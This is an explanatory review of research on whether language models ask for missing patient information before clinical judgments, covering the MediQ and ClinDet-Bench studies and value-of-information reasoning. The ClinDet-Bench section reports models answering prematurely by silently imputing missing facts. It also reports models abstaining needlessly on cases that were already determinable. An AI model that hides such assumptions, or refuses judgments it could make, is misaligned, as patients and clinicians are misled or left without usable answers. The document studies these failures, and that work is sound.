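# Whether language models ask for missing information before high-stakes clinical judgments

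## Missing information and the choices open to an adviser

In research on large language models, information seeking means asking for facts missing from a request before answering it. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from text and write replies to what people type. People ask them medical questions that leave out details, usually because they do not know which ones matter. A good doctor asks for the missing details. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models do the same, and a common finding is that the models give a definite judgment instead.

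A patient might ask a model what dose of a drug to take without mentioning their kidneys. The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so a dose that suits most adults can build up to a harmful level in someone with kidney disease. A hospital manager might paste in a table of each surgeon's operations and deaths and ask whether a surgeon with more deaths than her colleague should stop operating. The table has no information on case mix, which is the make-up of a clinician's patients by severity of illness, age, other conditions, urgency and type of procedure. A surgeon who takes frail patients and emergencies can have more deaths than an equally skilled colleague who does not.

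In both requests the model acts as an adviser, since someone may act on its judgment. Both also have missing information, meaning facts the model was not given that could affect that judgment. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler case. An owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give the dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. The gap is hard to miss because nobody can calculate the dose without the weight. The gaps in the kidney and surgeon requests are easier to miss, because an adviser can answer either one with a fluent reply that looks complete.

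### Five possible replies

An adviser in this position can do five things. It can answer, meaning it gives a definite judgment. It can give a conditional answer, which states which missing fact the judgment depends on and how that fact would change it. It can ask a clarifying question, requesting a specific missing fact from the user before it judges. It can abstain, declining to judge without necessarily seeking more information. Or it can defer, handing the decision to a clinician or another human. The example replies below are invented.

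| Action | The patient's dose | The surgeon with more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Take the standard adult dose." | "Yes, she should stop operating." |
| Answer conditionally | "The standard dose if your kidneys work normally. With kidney disease you may need less." | "If both surgeons treated similar patients, the gap is a concern. If hers were much sicker, it may not count against her." |
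| Ask | "Do you have kidney disease, and what did your last kidney test show?" | "How old and how ill were each surgeon's patients, and how many were emergencies?" |
| Abstain | "I can't recommend a dose." | "I can't judge this from these figures." |
| Defer | "Your pharmacist or prescriber should set this dose." | "The hospital's clinical review panel should decide this." |

A definite answer is sometimes right, but it is premature when the available facts still allow more than one conclusion. An adviser can reach a premature answer through imputation, which means filling in a missing fact with a plausible value and reasoning as if it were known. For example, an adviser asked about a dose might assume that the patient has working kidneys. Most people who ask do, so the guess will often be correct, but a patient for whom it is wrong cannot tell that the adviser made it. In a medical example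 from *Abstain-R1* (2026), several baseline models inferred details that the case did not state and chose a diagnosis, while Abstain-R1, a model trained to recognise unanswerable questions, pointed to the missing information and refused to answer.

Refusing to answer can leave a patient unable to continue. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) watched 73 skin-cancer patients practise wound care with a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 67 depended on information that was not in the written procedure, such as what the patient was holding or had already done. One such question was "Is this the tape?" The assistant could not see the object, but replying "I don't know" would leave the patient stuck with an open wound dressing. A reply such as "It's the tape if one side is sticky" would let the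 patient continue, because they can check whether one side is sticky.

Conditional answers work only when the user knows the missing fact or can find it out. A patient who has never had a kidney test can do little with "if your kidneys work normally", and a manager in a hurry may read only the first half of the sentence. An adviser can reduce this risk by combining conditional answers with questions. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, includes a prompt that tells a model to ask focused questions when missing information could materially change the answer, to give useful guidance under explicit assumptions where possible, and not to invent facts about the patient. All four models tested with the prompt scored higher with it on a test of clinical conversations.

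Abstaining and deferring can look alike, and researchers do not always separate them. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as refusal to answer but allows for a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and partial answers. A user who reads "I can't recommend a dose" may guess, whereas "ask your pharmacist" gives them a next step. Deferring helps only if the person consulted has the missing fact or thinks to look for it, so a review panel that receives only the outcome table the model had is no better placed to judge.

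### When a question is worth asking

*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that unnecessary questions in an emergency, or unnecessary invasive tests, can harm patients even when the final conclusion is correct. It also cites research on clinical training in which experts concentrated on the information a decision needed, while trainees collected more unnecessary information. Always asking is therefore a poor rule, and an adviser needs some way to tell useful questions from ones that only cause delay.

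Decision theory has had one since the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace it to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and by Howard in 1966, and apply it to language models. The adviser first works out the value of deciding now: for each available action it multiplies the result in every possible situation by the probability of that situation, adds these up, and keeps the best total. Next it imagines each reply the user might give, revises its probabilities accordingly, and finds the best total again. It averages those totals over the possible replies, weighting each by how likely it is. The rule is then

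ask if: (expected result of deciding after the reply) − (cost of asking) > (expected result of deciding now).

In an invented example, a drug is worth +10 to a patient without a certain allergy and −100 to a patient who has it. Withholding the drug is worth 0 either way. The adviser does not know whether this patient has the allergy and puts the probability at 5%.

- Giving the drug now: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5.
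- Withholding it now: 0.
- Asking first, then giving it only if there is no allergy: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5.

The best decision without asking yields 4.5 and the best decision after asking yields 9.5, so the question is worth up to 5. The adviser should ask if the delay and bother of asking are a smaller loss than that. Nineteen times in twenty, the reply will be "no allergy" and the adviser will do what it would have done without asking. The question's whole value comes from the one patient in twenty who has the allergy, for whom it prevents a loss of 100.

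The figure of 5 assumes that patients know whether they have the allergy and answer truthfully. If a fifth of patients with the allergy do not know about it and answer "no", while everyone without it answers correctly, 1% of all patients still receive a drug that harms them. Asking first then yields 8.5, and the question is worth 4 rather than 5.

Withholding the drug without asking also does badly in this framework. If the probability of the allergy is raised to 20%, giving the drug at once has an expected result of −12, so an adviser that cannot or will not ask should withhold it and accept 0. An adviser that asks can expect 8, because four in five patients turn out to be able to take the drug. When the adviser doesn't ask, those patients lose the drug's benefit, which is easy to overlook because nobody would record them as victims of an error.

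A question is worth nothing when no reply to it could change what the adviser does. Suppose the allergy caused only a mild rash, so that the drug was still worth +2 to an allergic patient. The adviser would then give the drug after either reply. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that a reply's information value cannot be positive if it changes neither the adviser's beliefs, nor what the adviser has permission to do, nor the value of any later action. A missing fact is decision-relevant if at least one of its possible values would change the judgment. A judgment is determinable if it comes out the same whatever the missing facts are, and Watanabe and co-authors have developed a formal test for this. Even a decision-relevant fact may not justify a question. If the allergy affects one patient in ten thousand, the question in the example is worth 0.01, which the harm from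 almost any delay outweighs.

Whether the user can correct a mistake afterwards also matters. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and being corrected. When corrections were easy, asking often brought no benefit. On a household-planning task without medical content, the same method satisfied users' preferences about 6% more often than a policy of always asking. An assistant can reasonably count on easy correction when the task is laying a table, but a patient cannot take back an overdose, and a hospital that suspends a surgeon because it misread the figures will find the damage to her hard to undo.

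People seem to roughly follow the rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) call the same quantity expected regret, the amount an agent can expect to lose by acting now rather than with full information. In the allergy example, it is again 5% of 100, or 5. About 120 people read short scenes and rated how likely they would be to act or to ask. In some scenes a mistake meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and in others it meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Ambiguity raised the rating for asking a clarifying question by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, while higher stakes raised it by only four or five.

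Language models can apply the rule if someone sets up the calculation for them. Dong and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave 10 points for a correct diagnosis among 15 diseases and 1 point for a correct guess among 100 animals, with the same small penalty for each question. In one comparison, the rule kept the model asking about the patient for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it. But the experimenters supplied the payoffs, and the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. An adviser facing the hospital manager has no payoff table, though it can still see that it is weighing a request to the records department against a surgeon's career and the safety of her next patients.

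### What different tests can show

Most medical tests of language models present a patient's case and a question with several possible answers. The case contains everything needed to choose among them, so the model never has to decide what to do about missing information. Watanabe and colleagues note that recent models score close to the maximum on tests derived from medical licensing examinations, and that such examinations typically provide the information a decision needs. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can use the facts it is given, but little evidence that it would notice if one were missing.

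The scoring can even favour a guess over a request for more information. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, took multiple-choice questions based on the United States medical licensing examination under an instruction not to ask anything. It got 86% right with the full patient record and still got 58% right with only part of it. The format gives the model marks for those correct answers but no credit for asking for the rest of the record, even though in a clinic each answer based on a partial record would be a judgment made with information missing.

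Some researchers have therefore added an option to decline. This is an improvement, but Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, argue that a choice between answering and abstaining combines cases where another fact could settle the matter, and the adviser should get it, with cases that need a clinician. A test that records both as "abstained" cannot show whether the model knew that more information would help, could pick out a useful fact, or would change its judgment on learning it.

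In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues used a second language model to label each reply as an abstention or not. Their instructions count a request for clarification as an abstention, along with a statement that sets out several perspectives, so a model that asked about the patient's kidneys would get the same label as one that wrote "I don't know". That was adequate for their purpose of measuring how often models answer questions they should not, but it means that a high score can't show whether a model was seeking information or just refusing. Low scores are more informative. On questions from MediQ, a medical test with part of each patient's record removed, the models of 2024 and early 2025 abstained in almost none of the cases that called for it, so they can hardly have been asking questions either.

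When a multiple-choice list includes an option to abstain, the wording of that option greatly affects how often a model chooses it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took difficult published cases and replaced the correct diagnosis in the list with an option to decline. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose that option in over 50% of cases when it read "None of the Above", in 25% when it read "I don't know" and in 20% when it read "I need assistance", the wording closest to asking for help. The test removed the right answer rather than a fact about the patient, so these figures do not directly measure information seeking. They do suggest caution about treating any single abstention rate as a measure of a model's general willingness to abstain.

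A test of whether a model asks for missing information has to let it ask questions and has to answer them. In an interactive test, the model starts with part of a patient's record, can question a simulated patient who holds the rest, and can give its judgment at any point. In *MEDIQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) built an early and influential test of this kind by converting existing examination questions. They found that models without an explicit option to ask a question never asked one.

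## MediQ: models given part of a patient's record and allowed to ask

Li and colleagues took the cases for MediQ from two existing collections. MedQA is a large set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with a paragraph about a patient and several possible answers. CRAFT-MD supplied 140 dermatology cases in much the same format, 100 from an online question bank and 40 written by clinicians. From each record they kept the patient's age, sex and chief complaint (the main reason for the visit) and hid the rest. They named the converted sets iMedQA and iCRAFT-MD.

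A case in Li and colleagues' conference slides shows how much this removes. A 27-year-old woman, nine weeks into her first pregnancy, attends a prenatal visit, and the question asks for the most likely cause of her anaemia. The options are vitamin B12 deficiency, gestational anaemia, iron deficiency and thalassaemia trait, an inherited blood condition. The model is given nothing else, so it would be guessing if it answered at this point. The hidden part of the record says that she is a vegetarian who emigrated from Nepal and gives her blood results, including an unusually small average red-cell size. This is strong evidence against B12 deficiency, which typically makes red cells larger.

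### The patient and the expert

A second language model plays the patient, so the results depend on how faithfully it answers. Li and colleagues tried three versions, all running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The direct version received only the record and the question. It sometimes replied with a bare "Yes" and sometimes invented facts. In one case, it replied that the patient had started insulin the week before, although the record listed no medication. The second version was instructed to use only the record and to decline questions the record did not cover, but it sometimes added inferences. In the third, Fact-Select, a model first splits the record into single facts, such as "Patient is not on any medications." The patient model then replies with at most two facts that answer the question. If none does, it replies that the patient cannot answer and that the doctor should not ask again.

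The record supported 89.1% of the statements in Fact-Select's replies, compared with 62.8% for the instructed version and 55.9% for the direct one. Fact-Select copies lines from the record, so it would be expected to do well on this measure. Better evidence comes from a manual check in which annotators compared pairs of replies to 500 questions. Excluding ties, Fact-Select's reply won 64% of the time, while the other two versions won 36% and 37%. The researchers used Fact-Select from then on.

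The model under test plays the "expert". It first writes a paragraph about the case, prompted to list the features a doctor would need and to consider whether it has them all. In the simplest interactive version, the next prompt tells it to reply with the letter of an option if it is confident, and otherwise to ask the patient one specific question. After each answer from the patient, it gets the same choice. The researchers recorded whether the final option was right and how many questions the model had asked.

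### What the option to ask did

Models without this option never asked anything, but the format left them little room to do so. In the single-turn tests of Llama-2, an older family of open models from Meta, the prompt told the model to respond with only the correct answer choice, so asking a question would have violated the instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a model does in an ordinary chat, where questions aren't forbidden.

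When models could ask questions, every model answered most of its cases without asking any, even though it had just written a paragraph about what a doctor would need to know. Within each model family, the larger model asked more questions and was more accurate.

Li and colleagues compared the interactive version with three in which the model could not ask for more information. One gave the model the full record, another gave it only the opening facts, and the last gave it only the question and answer options, with no information about the patient. The table shows the percentage of cases each model got right. The final column shows results for an improved interactive version, described below.

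| Test | Model | Full record | Opening facts | No facts | Option to ask | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMedQA | Llama-3-8B | 68.1 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 33.0 | 45.8 |
| iMedQA | Llama-3-70B | 84.7 | 58.5 | 46.3 | 55.1 | 60.9 |
| iMedQA | GPT-3.5 | 55.8 | 45.6 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 50.2 |
| iMedQA | GPT-4 | 79.7 | 54.5 | 42.2 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| iCRAFT-MD | Llama-3-8B | 76.4 | 51.4 | 29.3 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
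| iCRAFT-MD | Llama-3-70B | 82.1 | 60.7 | 52.9 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| iCRAFT-MD | GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 53.6 | 29.3 | 45.0 | 59.3 |
| iCRAFT-MD | GPT-4 | 91.4 | 67.9 | 43.6 | 73.6 | 84.3 |

GPT-3.5's results on iMedQA show the pattern for which people usually cite MediQ. The model got 55.8% of cases right with the full record, 45.6% with only the opening facts and 36.7% with no facts about the patient. When it started with the opening facts and could ask questions, its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 42.2%, even though replies could only add to what it knew. The drop is 3.4 percentage points, or about 7.5% in relative terms. MediQ reports most of its headline results in relative terms, which makes the change look about twice as large.

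MediQ reports an average relative fall of 11.3% across all the models. This doesn't quite match its table, where a plain average of the eight rows gives a fall of about 9% and the four iMedQA rows alone give about 12%. The effect also varied between models. GPT-4 gained from being allowed to ask on both tests, by 0.9 points on iMedQA and 5.7 on iCRAFT-MD. Llama-3-70B gained 1.4 points on iCRAFT-MD but lost 3.4 on iMedQA. Llama-3-8B lost the most, 19 points on iMedQA, which accounts for about half of the average fall.

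GPT-4's gains are too small to support a firm conclusion. The gain on iMedQA is within the margin of error, and the gain on iCRAFT-MD amounts to eight of 140 cases. The safest interpretation is that the option to ask questions didn't hurt GPT-4 and probably helped it little, but did hurt the weaker models. In all five runs on iCRAFT-MD, GPT-3.5 scored between 5.7 and 9.3 points lower with the option than with the opening facts alone.

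### Why accuracy fell

To find the cause, Li and colleagues edited GPT-3.5's iMedQA conversations. Many of its questions had no answer in the patient's record, and many repeated earlier questions, especially ones the patient had already failed to answer. Removing either the unanswerable or the repeated questions raised accuracy by about 2 points. Removing both raised it no further, probably because they were largely the same questions.

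The format of the conversation also affected scores. The researchers rewrote the exchanges as a paragraph of plain statements about the patient, closer to the documents from which language models mostly learn. When they also removed repeated questions, GPT-3.5 scored 5.7 points higher than with the original conversation and 2.3 points higher than with the opening facts alone. Its questions had therefore brought in some useful information that it failed to use in dialogue form.

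A doctor might sensibly ask about a family history of anaemia, but the simulated patient cannot answer if the examiner left it out of the record. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, criticises MedQA for omitting information that some of its questions require, which penalises models for failing to reason about facts they never had. MediQ may inherit this problem. If a record lacks a necessary fact, a model cannot get it by asking, and even the "full record" score is lower than a model with complete information could reach.

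The conversations cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy in every model, either. Llama-3-8B fell to 33.0% on iMedQA, below the 40.4% it scored with no information about the patient, yet it asked no questions in most cases. For the conversations alone to explain its drop, its accuracy would have had to fall by more than 38 points in the minority of cases where it asked something. It seems more likely that the change of prompt also lowered its accuracy in cases where it asked nothing. The experiment measured the combined effect of a different prompt and any questions that followed, so "asking lowers accuracy" is a loose summary of the result.

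The researchers also suspected that, instead of asking, a model fills in missing facts by assuming a typical patient and choosing the most common option. To test this, they identified the option that GPT-3.5 considered most common for each question and counted how often its answer matched. The answers matched 50.0% of the time with no facts about the patient, 40.2% with the opening facts and 43.4% with the full record. The researchers describe this as a decreasing pattern, but the rate rises at the last step, so the evidence for their idea is weak once the model has any facts. Always choosing the most common option would also be a poor strategy, since it would have been right only 33.7% of the time.

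### Rating confidence before answering

In the simple version, a single prompt tells the model to either ask a question or give an answer, without explicitly assessing its confidence. Li and colleagues then made the model assess its confidence in a separate step. They call this step an abstention module, although a model that "abstains" here goes on to ask the patient a question. They tried three formats for this step.

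- **Numerical.** The model states the probability, from 0 to 1, that it can pick the right option. It asks a question if the number is below a set threshold.
- **Binary.** The model says yes or no to whether it is confident enough to answer.
- **Scale.** The model chooses one of five ratings, each with a definition. "Somewhat Unconfident", for instance, means that there is evidence for more than one option, which is close to the condition that makes an answer premature.

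They could add two more techniques to any of these formats. With rationale generation, the model writes a short reason for its rating before giving it. With self-consistency, the model rates its confidence several times and the system averages the ratings, or takes the majority verdict in the binary format.

The choice of format made little difference by itself. Adding a rationale improved accuracy with all three formats. Self-consistency improved accuracy when combined with a rationale but lowered it otherwise. The most accurate version used the five-point scale, a rationale and three repetitions. In their slides, Li and colleagues pair it with a 90% confidence threshold, the strictest of the four they list.

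MediQ reports that this version improved accuracy by 22.3% over the simple option to ask, and closed 51.2% of the gap between the opening facts and the full record. These figures are for GPT-3.5 on iMedQA, and the paper's table gives slightly lower ones. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 50.2%, a gain of 8 points, or 19.0% in relative terms. GPT-3.5 scored 45.6% with the opening facts and 55.8% with the full record, so this version closed 4.6 points of the 10.2-point gap, or 45.1%. The choice of baseline matters more than this discrepancy. The simple option to ask had lowered accuracy by 3.4 points compared with answering straight away, so ratings, reasons and repeated prompts combined gained only 4.6 points over answering straight away.

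Even that result may be slightly inflated, since the researchers developed the method with GPT-3.5 on iMedQA cases and then reported the best threshold for each format. The results for other models and for iCRAFT-MD are a fairer test, and they vary widely. On iCRAFT-MD, GPT-4 scored 67.9% with only the opening facts and 84.3% when it could ask questions, which closed about 70% of the gap to its score with the full record. Llama-3-70B gained only 2.4 of a possible 26.2 points on iMedQA. On both tests, Llama-3-8B still did worse than when it answered from the opening facts alone.

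Part of the improvement came from asking more questions. As Li and colleagues raised the confidence threshold, the model asked more and got more cases right, until accuracy levelled off. They think many of the extra questions by then were irrelevant or repetitive. Making the model ask every patient the same number of questions worked less well, and accuracy fell once that number became too high. An adviser needs to ask more about some patients than others, which fits the rule that a question should be able to change the decision.

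The rest came from asking better questions, because the written reasons identified missing facts the model could ask about. When the researchers hid the reason from the step that writes the next question, versions with and without a rationale reached similar accuracy for the same number of questions. Accuracy improved when that step was given the reason. In one example, the model noted that the patient had listed current medications but had not mentioned any liver disease or allergies. It then asked about yellowing of the skin or eyes, abdominal pain and dark urine.

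A model can write out a reason and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The paper's appendix includes a sample reply about a 40-year-old woman with poor sleep, little appetite and tiredness, for whom the model has to choose between diazepam, paroxetine, zolpidem and trazodone. The model writes that her symptoms suggest depression, which would warrant drugs "like paroxetine or trazodone", and then that it is confident enough to answer. Its reason leaves two of the four options open, so the answer is premature by the model's own reasoning. An adviser could catch this kind of mistake by checking whether its explanation singles out one option.

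The researchers found that interaction helped more on harder, more clinical questions, where accuracy rose from 43.4% to 48.3%, but sometimes led to confusion in family medicine and psychiatry. Their most dramatic example is ophthalmology, where accuracy rose from 18.2% to 45.5%. Going from two to five correct answers out of eleven would produce those percentages, so the change may rest on very few patients. All of these gains came from prompting alone, and the same group later tried fine-tuning models on clinical questions.

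### How far the results carry

CRAFT-MD, an earlier test and the source of MediQ's dermatology cases, was also designed for conversations between a model and a simulated patient. Li and colleagues report that in 2023 its developers had already seen models in the doctor's role fail to draw out complete information. Because two groups noticed this weakness, it is less likely to have come from one group's prompts. However, the two tests share some of their material, and both rely on simulated patients.

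The models MediQ tested are now old. The GPT-4 in the table is a version from April 2024, and the researchers ran the Llama models in compressed form to save memory, which may have made them somewhat less accurate. The experiment cannot support a claim about models that did not exist when it was run, although Yang and Wu cited its result in October 2026 as an indication that seeking information "remains difficult for current models". The strongest model tested was also the only one that did no worse when it was allowed to ask questions.

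One later result suggests that newer models still need the missing facts. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* tested Qwen3-30B on MediQ's cases without letting it ask questions. On the dermatology cases, its accuracy fell from 91% with the full record to 69% with limited information. On the MedQA development cases, it fell from 88% to 60%. These drops of 22 and 28 points are close to those of GPT-4, which lost 23.5 points on the dermatology cases and 25.2 on iMedQA when it had only the opening facts. Qwen3-30B therefore depended on the hidden part of the record about as much as GPT-4 did, although it scored higher on MedQA with the full record. The experiment did not test whether Qwen3-30B would have asked for the missing information.

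The same figures point to a weakness in MediQ as a test of information seeking. Qwen3-30B got 69% of the dermatology cases right without asking anything, so most of its score comes from medical knowledge and educated guessing. The multiple-choice format contributes, because the options list the conditions to consider. Llama-3-70B answered 52.9% of the iCRAFT-MD cases correctly with no patient information at all. It may have picked up clues from the wording of the options, or seen some of the publicly available questions in training.

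Researchers have continued to use MediQ to develop better ways of deciding when to ask. In *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026), a language model guides a search through programs with different policies for when to keep asking and when to answer. The search starts from strategies like the ones above. It uses iMedQA cases for development and keeps iCRAFT-MD for the final test, so that the method isn't tuned on the cases that measure its success. It covers the two Llama-3 models from the original study and the newer Qwen-3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B. A policy found this way is still an addition to the model, so a hospital manager or patient using an ordinary chat window will not have it.

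A simulated patient is also an easier source of information than a real one. The prompt for writing questions invites the model to ask for test and examination results, and the patient supplies them if they are in the record. The pregnant woman in the anaemia case probably wouldn't know her average red-cell size. The simulated patient doesn't get tired of questions or have to wait a day for a blood test. MediQ counts questions but doesn't penalize them in its measure of accuracy, so a high confidence threshold looks better here than it would in a busy clinic.

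Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a medical question is hard to measure, so they use the accuracy of the final answer and the number of questions instead. Neither measure shows whether the model asked for the right information. In the anaemia case, one model could ask about smoking, learn nothing useful and still guess correctly, while another could ask for the red-cell size but misinterpret it and answer incorrectly. MediQ would score the first model higher on accuracy. Identifying which model asked the better question requires a test that scores the questions themselves, as some newer ones do.

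## ClinDet-Bench: telling when missing facts leave a judgment open

When a model in MediQ stops asking questions, the test cannot show whether it stopped too early or already knew enough. Telling these apart requires cases where we can prove whether the missing facts matter. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) built such cases from clinical scores in *ClinDet-Bench*. The same group wrote *When to Stop Asking*.

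A clinical score is a checklist that turns findings about a patient into points, with a threshold that guides treatment. CHADS2, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). A total of two or more means high risk.

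### Working out whether a judgment is open

Suppose that some items of a score are missing. Let S_min be the patient's total if every missing item scores as low as it can, S_max the total if every missing item scores as high as it can, and T the threshold. The judgment is determinable if

S_min ≥ T or S_max < T,

because the total then falls on the same side of the threshold whatever the missing items are. It is open if S_min < T ≤ S_max. Three invented patients, all aged 65, show how this works for CHADS2, where T is 2.

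- The first has high blood pressure and diabetes but no heart failure, and his stroke history is missing. His total is 2 without a stroke and 4 with one. He is at high risk either way, so the judgment is determinable.
- The second has heart failure but neither high blood pressure nor diabetes, and her stroke history is missing too. Her total is 1 without a stroke and 3 with one, so the judgment is open.
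- The third has never had a stroke and has neither high blood pressure nor diabetes, but nobody has checked for heart failure. His total is 0 or 1. He is below the threshold either way, so the judgment is determinable.

Stroke history affects the decision for the second patient but not for the first, so an adviser cannot rely on a fixed list of facts that always matter. An adviser can't rely on the number of missing facts either. In one of the paper's cases, a 65-year-old man has had a stroke and three other items are missing. His total lies between 2 and 5, so he is at high risk whatever the missing items turn out to be.

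Missing items can also matter in combination. If a patient has no points so far and both heart failure and diabetes are unknown, the total could be anything from 0 to 2, so the judgment is open even though neither item could reach the threshold alone. An adviser that checked each item while assuming the other was absent would wrongly conclude that nothing important was missing.

Unlike the decision rule from the 1960s, the test ignores probability. It counts even very unlikely values, so an open judgment doesn't always justify asking a question. Its advantage is that it gives a definite right answer without estimates of probabilities or harms. Programmers can use the same bounds to choose questions, and the idea extends to outcome tables.

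### How eight models did

Watanabe and co-authors chose 16 scores that doctors widely use and official guidelines include, among them CURB-65 for pneumonia and the Apgar score for newborn babies. A physician with ten years of experience wrote 94 short cases: 32 with every item present, 30 with items missing but enough information to reach a judgment, and 32 with too little information to reach one. For each case, the model had to say whether the patient met a criterion, such as "high risk", by answering "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". The model could not request missing items in this format, so ClinDet-Bench tests whether a model recognises a gap but not whether it would ask about it.

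The researchers first asked each model to explain every score, and the physician marked the explanations. They then tested each model only on the scores it had explained correctly, so that its mistakes could not be due to ignorance of the rules. OpenAI's o3-pro explained all 16 correctly, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick explained 11 correctly.

ClinDet-Bench used three prompts. The base prompt asked only for a final judgment, and the chain-of-thought prompt told the model to think step by step first. The safe prompt kept the step-by-step instruction and added a warning that mistakes could have extreme consequences and that the user would be "imprisoned and fined" for them. It also told the model to select "Unable to determine" if it was unsure.

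With complete information, every model got at least 93% of cases right under every prompt. The table gives the percentages for incomplete cases, with the three prompts in the order base, chain-of-thought, and safe.

| Model | Open cases | Determinable cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11, 57, 57 | 85, 81, 85 |
| o3-pro | 34, 38, 47 | 97, 97, 97 |
| GPT-4o | 57, 60, 70 | 82, 79, 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43, 50, 67 | 100, 100, 100 |
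| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57, 60, 77 | 93, 100, 93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64, 73, 86 | 81, 81, 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32, 36, 43 | 89, 96, 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62, 73, 69 | 80, 84, 72 |

Most of the mistakes were premature answers. Under the base prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised only 3 of its 28 open cases. Telling it to think step by step raised that to 16, so much of its low score probably came from answering without working through the items. The other models gained far less from the same instruction.

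A model could explain the scores correctly and still answer prematurely. The only model to explain all 16 correctly, o3-pro, was one of the weakest on open cases. Llama 4 Maverick explained the fewest but scored highest on open cases under the base and safe prompts. This comparison is rough because Llama 4 Maverick was tested only on the 11 scores it explained correctly, which may have been easier.

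Each percentage in the table is based on 21 to 32 cases, so one case changes the result by three to five percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 57% to 60% reflects one more correct answer. Each model answered each case only once per prompt, at a setting that makes answers vary between runs. Small differences between models therefore mean little. The gap between complete and open cases is much more reliable because it appears in every model. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so later models may do better.

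### What a warning changes

The safe prompt raised accuracy on open cases for six of the eight models. With it, Llama 4 Maverick got three more open cases right than with the chain-of-thought prompt, but four fewer determinable ones, and its accuracy on determinable cases fell from 81% to 62%. A doctor using the safe prompt with this model would have received fewer unfounded judgments, but would also have been told "Unable to determine" about patients whose risk was already clear.

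Watanabe and co-authors argue that this trade-off is general. Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt, those that were more accurate on open cases tended to be less accurate on determinable ones. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.45, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers conclude that models adjust how often they abstain overall, rather than identifying the cases that call for it.

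The correlation alone is weak support for that conclusion. It mixes differences between models with the effects of prompts, and the 24 points are not independent, because each model supplies three. The paper also says that reducing premature judgments "inevitably" increases unnecessary abstention, but its own table contradicts this. With the safe prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers on open cases rose from 15 to 20 out of 30 while it still made no mistakes on determinable cases, and GPT-4o improved on both kinds of case.

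A more direct check is to add up the cases for all eight models and separate two things a prompt might change. One is the overall readiness to say "Unable to determine". The other is discrimination, meaning how well the model reserves that reply for open cases. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use for this purpose, measures discrimination with a quantity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

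d′ = z(share of open cases with "Unable to determine") − z(share of determinable cases with "Unable to determine"),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A model that abstained equally often in both kinds of case would have a d′ of 0, however cautious it was. The figures below are a rough calculation from the published percentages. They count every mistake on a determinable case as an unnecessary abstention, although a few may have been wrong judgments.

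| Prompt | Open cases right (of 226) | Determinable cases right (of 214) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 190 | 1.07 |
| Chain-of-thought | 124 | 193 | 1.41 |
| Safe | 144 | 185 | 1.45 |

Thinking step by step improved discrimination, although GPT-5.2 supplied 13 of the 24 extra correct answers on open cases. Adding the warning barely changed discrimination. The models abstained more often in both kinds of case, much as they would if they had simply become more cautious. The researchers' conclusion about cautionary prompts therefore looks right for the group as a whole, though Gemini 3 Pro may be an exception. Under every prompt, d′ was well above 0, so the models' abstentions were far from random.

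A prompt that only makes a model more cautious can still be useful. Here it led to 20 fewer premature answers and 8 fewer correct judgments, which is a net benefit if a premature answer does at least as much harm as a needless delay. But ClinDet-Bench has about as many open cases as determinable ones, and a clinic may not. If four in five incomplete cases were determinable, the same changes in accuracy would mean losing about 15 correct judgments for every 9 premature answers prevented. The value of a warning therefore depends on where the hospital uses it, so someone would have to measure it there.

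Asking a model to check its own answer didn't solve the problem either. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model the case and its earlier reply and asked whether the reply was correct. Under the base prompt, o3-pro approved all 32 of its answers to open cases, though only 11 were right. Under the safe prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 11 of its 30 answers to open cases, but 10 of those 11 were right. Discarding the rejected answers would have removed those 10 correct abstentions and kept nearly all the premature judgments.

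### How models filled the gaps

The physician classified the models' 125 wrong answers under the chain-of-thought prompt by reading their written reasoning. (The paper gives the total number of answers as 333, but its case counts add up to 666.) Imputation accounted for 102 errors, or 81.6%. Another 18 were what the paper calls judgment based on incompleteness, where the model treated any gap as a reason to abstain or to choose the more severe verdict as a precaution. The remaining five fitted neither category.

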